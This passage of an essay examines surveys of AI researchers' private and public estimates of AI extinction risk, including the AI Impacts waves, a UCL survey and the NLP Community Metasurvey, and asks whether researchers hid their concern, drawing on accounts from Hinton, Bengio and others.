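The 2016 and 2022 waves went to people who had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, and drew 352 and 738 replies. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the October 2023 wave, which added four more venues and drew 2,778 replies. The fourth wave took place in December 2024, but AI Impacts did not publish the results, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, until September 2026. About 17% of the people invited replied in 2022, 15% in 2023 and roughly 10% in 2024.

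In 2023 the surveyors offered $50 for about 15 minutes' work and described the subject only as the future of AI progress. They promised to anonymise the results. Because respondents reached the questionnaire through a private link in an email, they had to take this promise on trust, as Braghieri's students did. Those who doubted it might have played down their worry in case a colleague saw their answers, or played it up because they recognised the surveyors' names and guessed what interested them.

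Every respondent got two questions about catastrophe. For the first, they had to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, then divide 100 percentage points among five long-run outcomes for humanity. The worst outcome was "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". For the second, they had to estimate the probability of AI "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Each respondent got one of three versions of this question at random. The first version named future advances in AI as the cause, the second named people's inability to control advanced AI systems, and the third was the same as the first version but covered only the next 100 years.

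In the table, a dash marks a question that the surveyors did not ask that year.

| Outcome | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad in the long run, assuming machines surpass human workers | median 5% | median 5%, mean 14% | median 5%, mean 9% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances | – | median 5%, mean 15.7% | median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from inability to control AI | – | median 10%, mean 20.5% | median 10%, mean 19.4% |
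| Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances within 100 years | – | – | median 5%, mean 14.4% |

Comparisons along a row are fairly safe because almost all the questions match those of the earlier waves, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). In the peer-reviewed version, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues add that researchers who published at the four new venues held similar opinions to those who published at the original two.

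Comparing answers down a column shows how much the wording matters. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so the version about control should have drawn lower answers than the general one. In 2023 it drew higher ones. Its median was twice as high, and its mean was 3.2 points higher, a difference of 2.7 times the standard error and so probably not due to chance. Perhaps mentioning a mechanism made the outcome easier to imagine.

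The word "disempowerment" also makes these figures hard to read as estimates of extinction alone. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, Grace acknowledges that respondents may put little of their probability on everyone dying, since some commented on other disasters. A researcher could answer 10% while thinking mainly of a permanent dictatorship run by machines, and consider extinction much less likely.

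### A median of 5% and a mean of 16%

The two most quoted figures from 2023, a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, come from the same set of answers. If ten researchers answered 0, 1, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80%, their median would be 5% and their mean 16.4%. Without the researcher who said 80%, the mean would fall to 9.3% and the median would stay at 5%. The mean therefore depends heavily on how alarmed a few very alarmed people are, which the median doesn't reflect.

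Four of those ten imaginary researchers give at least 10%. In the real survey, Grace and colleagues found that between 41% and 51% of respondents did, depending on the version of the extinction question. On the question about the long-run outcome, 38% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance, and one in ten gave it at least 25%.

In a 2023 survey, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from AI more likely than bad ones, and nearly half of that group still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. A researcher who holds both views and tells a conference only that AI will probably be good for humanity is reporting her view accurately but incompletely. Whether the omission counts as preference falsification depends on why she left out the risk.

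Some researchers who gave a high estimate of the risk also did not want to slow down, so in Kuran and Sunstein's terms, a researcher's risk judgment was a poor guide to her policy preference. When asked which pace of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity, 35% of respondents chose a slower one, 38% a faster one and 27% the current one.

### Did private worry rise?

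Between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, and many researchers signed public letters about AI, including the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*. Over the same period, the respondents' combined forecast for when machines will outperform humans at every task moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047. But their average estimate of the probability of extinction or disempowerment from AI advances barely changed, from 15.7% to 16.2%.

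Only 149 people had answered that question in 2022, so the comparison can't rule out a rise of up to about 4 points. A larger rise is unlikely, and the mean for extremely bad outcomes fell. Public alarm grew a good deal in a year when anonymous alarm in the wider field hardly grew. Kuran's theory predicts this pattern when people start to voice a worry they already had. The same pattern would appear if a few prominent people had changed their minds while thousands of others had not, or if the signatories had been worried for years and had never hidden it. Because the survey was anonymous, its results can't show which respondents were signatories.

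The apparent increase in the December 2024 figures may depend on which version of the question respondents answered. Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech news report, gives a median of 10% and a mean of 18% for extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* gives a lower quartile of 1% and an upper quartile of 25%. Neither specifies which version produced these numbers, and the phrase Smartmania paraphrases appears in all three versions of the question. If respondents answered the version about control, the median is the same as in 2022 and the mean has fallen.

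The new figures may pool several versions of the question. Smartmania reports 1,489 answers, or 94% of the 1,580 respondents, and in 2023 the three versions together drew answers from 95%. If so, the new figures should be compared with the pooled 2023 answers, which had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.6%. The mean would then have risen by 1.4 points, which chance could just about explain if the answers were as spread out as before.

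A small change in the answers could be enough to double the median from 5% to 10%. People tend to choose round numbers when they estimate small probabilities, and few write 7%, so the median tends to stay at 5% until about half the respondents say 10% or more. In 2023 that share was already between 41% and 51%, so the median could have doubled if one researcher in twenty changed their mind. The lower response rate in 2024 could also have doubled it without anybody changing their mind.

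Respondents to the fourth wave answered more than a year before the events of 2026, so their answers cannot reflect those events. This makes the wave useful as a record from before researchers began to speak out in September 2026.

### Five per cent and three per cent

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) reports a larger survey that seems to contradict all this. A team at University College London invited 99,516 people who had written AI papers on an online preprint archive, and analysed 4,260 responses from the summer of 2024. Asked to answer "What one thing most worries you about AI?" in their own words, about 3% of respondents named existential risk. Malicious use was the most common answer, at 11%, followed by misuse, misinformation and jobs.

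Both results can be true of the same person. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will wipe out or permanently disempower humanity, and is certain that criminals already use it to imitate people's voices and rob their parents. AI Impacts would record her 5%, and University College London would record her concern as malicious use. A hundred researchers like her would produce a median of 5% in the first survey and no mention of extinction in the second.

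A researcher who sees a 5% chance of human extinction may still worry more about fraud, even though that chance is worse in expectation than a great deal of fraud. People don't usually rank their worries by multiplying probability by harm. They think more about dangers that are near, familiar and partly their own responsibility.

The format of the question also keeps every share low. Answers varied so much that the most common worry got only 11%. Another 4% of respondents named alignment and control, meaning whether AI will do what people want, and some of them presumably had the same catastrophe in mind as the 3% did. O'Donovan and colleagues quote one of them, who worried about high-stakes decisions by systems that may not share our interests. Such decisions could lead to extinction, but also to much smaller harms, such as a bad loan.

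O'Donovan and colleagues treat the 3% as a corrective to the prominence of existential risk in the media and in policy. It is a fair corrective as a measure of what researchers think about unprompted, but it doesn't show that the other 97% consider extinction impossible, or even unlikely, because the team asked each respondent for only one worry. The respondents' general optimism doesn't settle the matter either. In this survey, 87% thought that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, but most of AI Impacts' respondents were optimistic too.

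The 3% counts against a simple version of the claim that researchers hide their worry. A researcher who answers 5% on a survey but otherwise rarely thinks about the risk is not suppressing a conviction. In Kuran's terms, she would gain little integrity by speaking up, so a small social penalty or indifference would keep her quiet. Researchers with a substantial worry to hide are more likely to be among the one in ten who put the probability of an extremely bad outcome at 25% or more. The gap between that group's share and University College London's 3%, or 7% with alignment and control included, is much smaller than the headline figures suggest.

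### Do the questions presuppose the risk?

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, has objected that AI Impacts' questions presuppose the risk. Respondents who doubt that a machine will ever outperform people at everything have no good way to answer a question that assumes one will. They can reject the premise only by skipping the question, and in 2023 the survey software didn't let them skip it and continue.

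The objection applies fully to the question about long-run outcomes. A researcher might think that the machines it describes have a 10% chance of ever existing and, if they did exist, a 20% chance of being extremely bad. She would correctly enter 20%, although her overall probability of catastrophe by this route is only 2%. The objection applies less to the extinction questions, because they cover any kind of future AI, and anyone who finds the idea absurd can enter 0.

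O'Donovan and colleagues make the broader criticism that asking researchers to forecast treats them as having privileged access to the future, hides how uncertain they are and leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk. They also note that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk.

AI Impacts replies that half of the respondents in 2023 got questions about misinformation, inequality and similar harms before the survey mentioned extinction. The surveyors had also tested the questions on people who thought aloud as they answered, and they used several wordings to check whether the results depended on the phrasing. Grace agrees that researchers' forecasts are unreliable but thinks they are still worth having, because people had often claimed that nobody who works in AI is worried about extinction, and rough forecasts are enough to refute that.

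This seems right about the claim she is refuting, since a moderate number of sincere answers well above zero is enough to refute it. But it doesn't address the worry that many respondents had no probability in mind until somebody asked for one. The most striking evidence for that comes from college graduates rather than AI researchers. In a 2023 study, Karger and colleagues found that graduates gave answers almost a million times lower after they saw examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and were told to answer in the form "1 in X".

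Grace responds that a researcher whose real estimate was one in a million would round it to 0 or 1%, not to 5%. She also points out that researchers who had thought a lot about the subject gave somewhat higher figures than the rest, though they had presumably met such comparisons already. They may, however, have thought a lot about it because they were worried. The result still limits what anyone can conclude when private and public numbers differ. If a researcher writes 5% on a form and tells a reporter that the risk is one in a million, she may be hiding her view from the reporter, or she may have been asked in a different way.

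### The people who did not answer

About 85% of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted in 2023 didn't take part, which could have made the results too high or too low. On the extinction question with the fewest high answers, 41% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%. By a rough calculation, the true share in the field would be 26% if researchers with that view were twice as likely as others to take part, and 58% if they were half as likely. Even if they were four times as likely, it would be 15%, which is still a lot of people in a field of many thousands.

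The more common suspicion is that worried researchers were keener to take part. AI Impacts concedes that this is probably true of people who work on AI safety, a few of whom wrote to check that their colleagues had received an invitation. But only 10% of respondents said that the social effects of smarter-than-human machines had been a particular interest of theirs. Among those who had thought about the subject little or very little, the median on the extinction questions was 5%, the same as for everyone. (One table in the preprint has 71% of the more thoughtful group giving an extremely bad outcome more than 10%. This can't be right if the same group's median was 5%, as the next table has it.)

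Hardly anyone left the survey when the questions about extinction appeared, though some sceptics would also be expected to leave then if they were avoiding the subject. About 95% of those who answered a first question reached the end, and on average 96% of those who saw a question answered it.

These checks work less well for sceptics who recognised the survey and never opened it. In 2024, AI Impacts included a link where people who declined could explain why. Only twelve people used it, and two of them mentioned wanting to prevent outcomes they expected from such research, including too much attention to long-term risks. Their replies show that such people exist, but twelve replies from tens of thousands of invitations are too few to estimate how many there are.

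The survey may also have missed some worried researchers. Grace and colleagues looked up public information on 369 people who had responded and 589 who hadn't. Researchers in industry were only 61% as likely to respond as the average, and those with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely. People in Asia were 84% as likely, and respondents who took their first degree there gave a median of 10% on the extinction questions, against 5% for those from Europe or North America. If people in Asia had responded at the average rate, the survey's figures might have been slightly higher.

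Fear could have the same effect. A researcher who dreads being linked to the subject may not trust even an anonymised survey enough to answer it, and the data would then be missing the people who hide their views the most. Comparing the jobs and citation counts of respondents and non-respondents wouldn't reveal this, since two engineers with identical careers can differ in how much they fear being linked to the subject.

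The University College London survey has the same problem more severely. O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started the survey. The 4,260 responses they analysed are about 4% of the invitations, and they offered no payment. Their sample also included social scientists who study AI and scientists who only use it, which made it broader, and 77% of respondents worked at universities or research organisations. If researchers at frontier labs think differently from academics, the difference would barely show in the results of a survey like this.

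### Companies, universities and small samples

Grace and colleagues compared researchers in industry and academia in 2023, and both groups gave a median of 5% on the extinction questions. So if company researchers sound calmer or more alarmed in public than professors do, a difference in typical private estimates is not the obvious explanation. But "industry" includes people who improve shopping recommendations as well as people who train the largest models, so frontier lab staff could give estimates far from the industry median without changing it.

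Severin Field's 2025 survey of 111 AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found that 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Someone who puts the risk at 1% could easily agree with that statement. Field also found that the least concerned experts tended to be the least familiar with the main ideas in AI safety. This fits sincere unconcern better than hidden concern, because people who hide a worry have usually heard of the ideas behind it. Familiarity could also result from worry, since worried people read more on the subject.

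Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers from frontier companies and universities about AI that does AI research. According to them, many in the field regard this as the most urgent risk, but researchers disagree about how dangerous it is, how soon it might come and whether it can happen at all. With 12 people in one group and 13 in the other, a difference between company and university staff would have to be around 40 percentage points to rule out chance. The interviewer also knows who is speaking, and a researcher might tell a colleague who studies these risks something that she wouldn't tell her manager or tick on a form.

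Survey results can depend heavily on who takes part. The organisers of a debate at Harvard adapted AI Impacts' general extinction question for their audience. Before the event, the audience's mean estimate was 50.5%, against 16.2% for the researchers surveyed in 2023. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes the gap partly to self-selection, as well as to changes in the wording and the two years between the surveys.

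That is a reason for caution about the quick polls that followed the public statements of September 2026. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favour slowing or stopping frontier AI development. Opinion may have shifted considerably since 2023, when only 35% of AI Impacts' respondents preferred slower progress, but that survey asked which pace would make people optimistic and did not offer stopping as an answer. Researchers who had just watched colleagues resign in protest may also have been more inclined to answer the new survey. It is therefore weak evidence of a change in policy preferences, and even weaker evidence of what researchers think the chance of extinction is.

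### The other half of the comparison

The surveys make it hard to argue that AI researchers began worrying about extinction only in 2023 or 2026. In 2016, the median respondent already gave extremely bad outcomes a 5% probability. But the surveys record only what researchers say anonymously, and identifying preference falsification requires comparing that with what they say in public.

Suppose that 45 out of 100 conference authors privately put the risk at 10% or more, but only five of the hundred have ever said so in public. Some of the other 40 may be hiding their view, and perhaps nobody ever asked the rest. If the same hundred people answered again under their own names and 43 still gave at least 10%, almost all of the 40 had been silent because nobody had asked them. If only 15 did, about 30 people had been willing to state the view only anonymously.

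Existing lists of public statements are a poor substitute for this. Someone who signs a letter may be endorsing a policy, and someone who refuses may dislike the other signatories. The signatories also include people who have never published at NeurIPS and so could not have been in the survey. (In 2023 AI Impacts asked some respondents about other researchers' views as well, but a guess about one's colleagues is neither half of the comparison.)

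A better starting point may be the hundreds of 2023 respondents who let Grace and colleagues thank them by name in the paper, though not beside their answers. Somebody could ask them the original extinction question again, this time on the record. People who agree to be thanked in a paper on extinction risk are probably less shy about the subject than most, so any gap between their signed and anonymous answers would probably be wider in the rest of the field.

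## What AI researchers think their colleagues believe

In Kuran's model, a worried researcher decides whether to speak up by guessing how many of her colleagues will. If most researchers guess too low, a field can look calm even though many researchers in it are worried.

### The smoke-filled room

The best-known version of this argument comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the earliest people to warn of extinction from AI. *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) compares people who think about artificial general intelligence (AGI, loosely a machine that can do most intellectual work as well as a person) to students in a room filling with smoke.

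In a 1968 experiment, the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to fill out a questionnaire and then let smoke into the room. According to Yudkowsky, a student alone responded 75% of the time. Of eight groups of three students, five did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. If each of the three had been as likely to respond as a student alone, at least one would have responded in about 98% of groups. A student sitting with two actors who pretended to be indifferent responded only 10% of the time.

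Yudkowsky explains this as pluralistic ignorance. Nobody wants to look panicky, so each student tries to look calm while glancing at the others, who are doing the same. He adds that people mistake their fear of looking foolish for doubt about whether there is a fire. A fire alarm removes that fear because everyone hears it and knows that the others do too, although he considers it weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door. He expected that no development in AI would make people feel similarly free to worry about AGI, so anyone waiting for one would wait until it was too late.

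The students who stayed put, however, told Latané and Darley that they had decided the smoke was not from a fire. Many took it for steam or vapour from the air conditioning, and two thought it was a truth gas meant to make them answer the questionnaire honestly. If they were sincere, the others' calm had changed what they believed, as in an informational cascade, and a secret ballot would have found hardly any hidden fear. Latané and Darley leaned towards an explanation of this kind. In their earlier experiment, people were slower to help a stranger having a seizure when they thought four others could also hear it. Embarrassment does not explain this well, because none of the others could see what they did.

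### Going first

Katja Grace of AI Impacts agreed that fear of judgement probably makes people slower to react to danger, but she didn't think they were waiting for an alarm. In *Beyond Fire Alarms* (2021), she pointed to a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment in which an alarm also rang, and people sitting with calm actors still stayed in their seats. She suspected people leave buildings when an alarm rings mostly because it wakes them, the noise is unbearable, or the university will make trouble if they stay.

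In Grace's experience, groups respond to danger gradually. One person asks whether anyone else smells something, another says it might be smoke, and a third gets up to look. Fear of judgement slows this down. Grace was once with colleagues in a foreign city when they heard a loud bang. They joked about it and changed the subject, but she kept worrying and secretly looked it up on her phone. She also cites scientists' worries about recombinant DNA, which began with a few people and grew despite opposition from colleagues, without any single event settling the matter.

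Grace disputes that AI lacks signals. She argues that a nervous person needs something to point to other than her own judgement. A researcher who says that AI seems frightening to her invites others to question her judgement, and she risks less if she cites a program that writes code or Grace's own survey of machine-learning researchers. Grace thought a public warning from someone like Stephen Hawking was more like a fire alarm than a computer's victory at the board game Go was, because a person has taken responsibility for saying that there is danger.

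Someone still has to be the first to leave the room, and Grace guesses that the step from nobody to one person often matters most. The first person risks her reputation on there being a fire. The others may think her silly, but each now considers a fire a little more likely and supposes that the rest do too, so the second person has less to lose. Both kinds of cascade occur here, because her exit changes what people believe as well as what they fear. Later, the people in the car park have one another's approval and may feel some disdain for those still inside, so joining them takes little courage. Grace suggests that someone writing essays that urge everyone to leave may already lead a group that others can join quite comfortably.

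She is also unsure that fear is what embarrasses people, since she finds it about as hard to wear a cape in public, correct a professor's equation in a full lecture hall or be the first to dance. One possible explanation she considers is that walking out in front of a group amounts to asking it to follow, and so to claiming a status one may not have. Announcing that one is just an unreasonably cautious person should make it harder to leave if people are ashamed of fear, and easier if they are shy of claiming status. Her intuition is that it makes it easier. If so, a doctoral student might readily admit over lunch that AI frightens her and still not dare to tell the field to stop.

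Grace's evidence here is mostly anecdote and introspection, as she says, and she allows that groups may be right to react less than individuals do. Three people who each doubt that the smoke means danger have more evidence between them than one person has alone. But if researchers really do hide their concern about AI by appearing calm, as both she and Yudkowsky suspect, they should tend to think their colleagues are less worried than they are, which can be checked.

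### The NLP Community Metasurvey

In May and June 2022, a team led by Julian Michael surveyed researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. The team asked them to give their own opinions and to guess how many of their peers shared them (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022, *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*).

The target group was everyone who had co-written at least two papers published in the previous three years at venues of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the field's main professional society. Of the 480 people who completed the survey, 327 belonged to this group, about 5% of its 6,323 members. Respondents rated 32 statements on a four-point scale from "agree" to "disagree", and could opt out if they found a statement ill-posed or felt too poorly informed. After each batch of statements, they guessed what share of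 the target group would agree at least weakly, choosing one of five ranges from 0–20% to 80–100%. Michael and colleagues converted each guess to the midpoint of its range and averaged the results.

The table uses the averages in the peer-reviewed version of 2023 and leaves out people who took no side.

| Statement | Average guess | Actual agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Automation by AI could plausibly change society this century at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did | 57% | 73% |
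| Decisions by AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war | 37% | 36% |
| NLP researchers should make it a significant priority to understand AGI and its risks and benefits | 56% | 58% |
| Scaled-up versions of existing techniques will solve practically any important problem in NLP | 47% | 17% |
| NLP researchers should draw more on neighbouring sciences | 53% | 82% |
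| The field focuses too much on benchmarks | 65% | 88% |
| Most NLP research is of dubious scientific value | 48% | 67% |

On average, respondents judged their colleagues' concern about catastrophe almost exactly right. They underestimated by 16 points how many expected AI to transform society, but people can expect a transformation without worrying about it. Their largest mistakes were about how to do research. They thought nearly half their colleagues believed scale would solve everything, when about one in six did, and they underestimated by 29 points how many wanted to learn from linguistics, cognitive science and similar fields.

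### How good were the guesses?

Michael and colleagues warn that people who are unsure tend to guess near 50%, which would make any popular view look less popular than it is. Their results fit this pattern. For each of the nine statements that more than 70% of respondents agreed with, the average guess was 14 to 29 points too low. The 16-point error about societal change is within that range, so it isn't evidence that researchers were reluctant to say how powerful AI might become.

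The same tendency makes the accurate guess about catastrophe less impressive. Between 30% and 42% of respondents agreed with each of seven statements, and the average guess was within 11 points of the actual figure for all seven. The tendency could also hide an underestimate. If a third of respondents had no idea and chose the middle range, the others must have guessed about 30% on average to produce the overall average of 37%, and their guesses would have been 5 or 6 points too low. The underestimate could be larger if more people guessed blindly, but the result is hard to reconcile with a field in which nearly everyone thought that nearly everyone else was unworried.

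The average guess can also be accurate when individual guesses are not, and a researcher deciding whether to speak acts on her own guess. Respondents' guesses typically missed by 18 to 21 points across the survey, and those who were completely confident in their guesses had the largest average error. If the true figure were 37%, and 55 of 100 researchers guessed 10% while the other 45 guessed 70%, the average guess would be exactly right, but more than half of them would have badly underestimated their colleagues' concern. Something similar happened when respondents guessed how many of their peers agreed that governments should regulate NLP. The average guess of 35% was close to the actual 41%, but 31% of respondents thought that fewer than a fifth would agree.

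The wording is also a problem. *Survey of NLP Researchers*, a forum post about the results by one of the team, reports that people read the statement about catastrophe in very different ways, and that some thought of software failures that lead to weapons launches. A commenter objected that "plausible" could mean a 1% chance to one person and barely imaginable to another. Other respondents told the survey team that they would have agreed if the comparison had been milder than nuclear war. Michael and colleagues reply that vague wording should affect the guesses and the answers equally. This is reasonable for the number of people who agree, but it doesn't address how strongly they feel. A researcher could guess correctly that 36% of her colleagues would agree with the statement and wrongly suppose that hardly any of them are seriously worried about it.

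The errors about other statements show how people come to misjudge a field. Michael and colleagues suggest that public discussion of ever-larger models didn't represent what most NLP researchers thought. About three-quarters of respondents followed the field on Twitter, where people can easily mistake a confident minority for a majority even if nobody hides their views. The statement about dubious research looks more like hidden dissent. Respondents underestimated agreement with it by 19 points, but by only 7 for a statement about language understanding that had the same level of agreement. Michael and colleagues think that critics of the field's standards may be reluctant to speak up, or that colleagues who hear them take them for outliers. If they are right about the reluctance, these researchers were warier of calling their colleagues' work dubious than of saying that AI might cause a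 catastrophe.

### Silence without a mistake

When people misjudge one another's views, a public statement can free them to act on their own just by correcting the error, as the Saudi experiment suggested. In the spring of 2022, a headline that a third of NLP researchers found an AI catastrophe plausible would have matched what the average respondent already thought, though it could have surprised those who had guessed far too low.

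The worried NLP researchers also differed from the Saudi men in being a minority. A Saudi man who kept quiet for fear of standing alone was wrong about his neighbours, but an NLP researcher who kept quiet because she thought most of her colleagues disagreed with her was right, so her silence was not a case of pluralistic ignorance. She may still have been falsifying her view, and she could have spoken safely only if her colleagues changed their minds or tolerated disagreement.

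The survey also left out the belief that bears most directly on harm to a researcher's reputation. Respondents guessed how colleagues would answer a questionnaire, but not how those colleagues would treat someone who voiced the same views in a seminar. A researcher may know that a third of her field agrees with her and still expect that third to stay silent while everyone else laughs.

Publishing a survey can be useful even when researchers already guess their colleagues' views accurately. Michael and colleagues remark that NLP researchers were divided over AGI and already knew it, but that after the survey they could also know that their colleagues knew it. A worried researcher could then cite the figure to a sceptical colleague without asking him to trust her judgement, as Grace had recommended. The team did not follow up to find out whether the survey made anyone bolder.

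People outside the field may have been more mistaken than those in it. One commenter on the forum post, who followed work on AI alignment, had expected fewer NLP researchers to take AGI seriously or to consider it catastrophic than actually did. A single comment is weak evidence, but it fits the earlier finding that people judge their own group more accurately than other groups. People who say that AI researchers are secretly terrified, or that none of them are worried, are often outside the field themselves.

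### Since ChatGPT

The metasurvey closed about five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so these guesses predate most of the public argument about extinction. They also come from a narrow group. About 58% of respondents lived in the United States, compared with 35% of the society's members, and many had heard of the survey on Twitter. Only about 70 respondents (22%) worked in industry, too few to show what staff at frontier labs thought of one another, even if a few of them worked at such labs.

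Researchers' guesses about each other may have become more or less accurate since then. They can now draw on published surveys and colleagues' signatures on letters. But they have also heard a great deal from a few very alarmed and very dismissive people, and in 2022 loud opinions about scale had badly misled NLP researchers about their colleagues' views. *AI Fire Alarm Scenarios*, a later blog post that cites Grace, defines a fire alarm as roughly anything that makes 90% of AI researchers sound more worried than the writer Brian Christian did at the time. This could happen without any researcher changing their mind, and anyone who then judged the field by what researchers said would overestimate how worried they were in private.

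The opinion of the whole field may hardly matter to staff at a lab. An engineer there needs to know what her team and managers think, and especially what they would hold against her. Guesses about disapproval are harder to check than guesses about opinions, because few people will admit in a survey that they would think less of a colleague for fearing extinction.

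## Researchers' own accounts of why they kept quiet

Colleagues' disapproval is hard to measure in a survey, but people who feared it can describe it. By the end of 2025, a handful of researchers had talked about what held them back. Some cited colleagues' disapproval, some their employer's interests, and some a contract. The difference matters because only deterrents that depend on other people's opinions weaken directly as more people speak.

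### Colleagues

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has long complained that AI researchers turn defensive when somebody brings up extinction risk. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he goes through the arguments they use to dismiss it and treats many as denial or deflection. But Russell was warning people in public the whole time, so he can describe the hostility but not what it is like to keep quiet because of it. Defensiveness isn't a sign of hidden worry either, because a researcher who sincerely thinks her work is harmless will also be annoyed when someone tells her it might kill everyone.

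Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, claimed that many people were keeping their worries private. When his organisation published its one-sentence statement on extinction in May 2023, he called it a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had expressed concern only in private. *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) also quotes him as saying that even people in AI wrongly believed there were only a handful of "doomers".

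Hendrycks was well placed to know because his organisation was collecting the signatures. For the same reason, worried people were more likely to confide in him than calm ones were, and he had an interest in suggesting that more people agreed with the statement than had signed it. He didn't say how many people had kept quiet, and Roose doesn't quote him on why they did. The anonymous surveys support his claim that people worried privately, but what he said about misperception doesn't fit the 2022 NLP metasurvey, in which the average guess about colleagues' concern was almost exactly right.

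"Coming-out" is also an odd description of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI and the statement's most famous signatory from industry. Earlier that month, he had told a Senate subcommittee that the technology could "go quite wrong". In a 2025 interview transcribed by The Singju Post, Geoffrey Hinton, whose neural network research underlies most of today's AI, recalled that Altman had said years before, quite happily, something that amounted to AI probably killing us all. Hinton thought Altman had since become reassuring, and suspected money and power were the reason. If so, Altman voiced the worry first and hid it later. Hinton also said he doesn't know Altman, who may simply have become less worried.

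Steven Bartlett, the podcaster interviewing Hinton, told him about a billionaire friend's claim that the head of one of the biggest AI companies says one thing in interviews and believes another. The executive supposedly expects a dystopia in which nobody works and doesn't care about the harm, so the story isn't about extinction. It is also secondhand, and both the friend and the executive are unnamed.

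### Looking the other way

Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal shared the Turing Award, computing's most prestigious prize, with Hinton and Yann LeCun. His August 2023 essay, *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, does not describe years of keeping a worry to himself.

He read a draft of Russell's book around 2019 and followed the argument. He thought it deserved attention but would matter only in the distant future, because he expected human-level AI to take decades or centuries. He carried on with his research, "somehow looking the other way". When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, he first looked for its failures. Within a month or two it had impressed him, and by the following summer he was 90% confident that human-level AI would arrive in 5 to 20 years.

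Bengio found it hard to think that his life's work might be destructive. In TIME's *Yoshua Bengio*, he compares it to believing you have acted well all your life and then hearing that you have been building a bomb. In the essay, he argues that people want to think of themselves as good, so they brush such thoughts aside or find comfort in reassuring arguments.

The discomfort of believing in the risk affected Bengio's private view, whereas Kuran's theory is about the penalties for admitting a belief. In a secret ballot in 2021, Bengio would probably have said, honestly, that he was largely unconcerned. A field full of researchers like him would report little concern in anonymous surveys without anyone falsifying their views.

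One scientist's example could still change such a field. Once someone of Hinton's standing has said that his own work may do great harm, others may find it easier to bear the same thought about theirs. More people would then speak, as in a reputational cascade, but their private views would also be changing.

Bengio suggests that the same psychology helps explain why leading researchers disagree so sharply about the risk. That is possible, but anyone can dismiss an opponent's view as denial. Researchers who are worried have self-serving reasons too, such as wanting their work to be important, and Bengio accepts that he may be biased himself. Discomfort also doesn't necessarily keep people quiet. By the 2025 interview, Hinton had been talking about the threat in public for two years, yet he said that he still hadn't come to terms with it emotionally and didn't like to think about what could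 happen to his children.

### Hinton and Google

Hinton's departure from Google in spring 2023 is the best-known example of a researcher leaving a company and then speaking out. He wrote on Twitter that he had left so he could talk about the dangers of AI "without considering how this impacts Google". According to DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023), he denied wanting to criticise the company, which he thought had acted very responsibly. Fast Company Middle East reported that he gave MIT Technology Review a similar explanation.

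In *The godfather of AI* (Lazarus, 2023), Hinton called his reasons for leaving Google complicated and gave three. He was 75 and finding technical work harder. He wanted to say good things about Google and thought people would be more likely to believe him if he no longer worked there. He also thought that people who work for an organisation inevitably censor themselves, even if nobody tells them what to say.

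A year later, Hinton gave age as his reason. "I left Google at the end of April of 2023 because I was old," he says in Galanos and Hinton (2024), an oral-history interview, adding that he used the opportunity to warn people about the existential threat. The two accounts are compatible but differ in emphasis, and a historian who had only the tweet would reach a different conclusion from one who had only the interview. If one man's account of his reasons can shift this much in 14 months, other people's recollections of why they kept quiet ten years ago deserve some caution.

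The self-censorship Hinton describes seems to have come more from consideration for an employer he liked than from fear. He worked half time, was near retirement and had sold his company to Google for $44 million, so he had little to lose. In Kuran's model, this could count as a small penalty for embarrassing one's friends, but the penalty wouldn't necessarily shrink if other people spoke out. Ten critical colleagues might make an eleventh less noticeable, or they might make a loyal employee more protective of the company.

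Hinton also can't have been hiding the worry for very long. He told Lazarus that he had always more or less ignored the possibility of AI wiping out humanity. He was shocked by PaLM, a Google language model that could explain why a joke was funny. Google announced PaLM in April 2022, about a year before he left the company. Like Bengio, he was sincerely unconcerned for most of his career and later changed his mind.

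Ridicule is an especially unlikely explanation for Hinton's silence. He told Galanos that when he was a graduate student at Edinburgh in the 1970s, nearly everyone there thought neural networks were a waste of time, and most of his meetings with his supervisor were shouting matches, but he kept working on them. He now thinks he survived only because his father and his supervisor were both Fellows of the Royal Society, so throwing him out would have been embarrassing. Students without such protection may have learned to keep their doubts to themselves.

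### OpenAI's exit agreements

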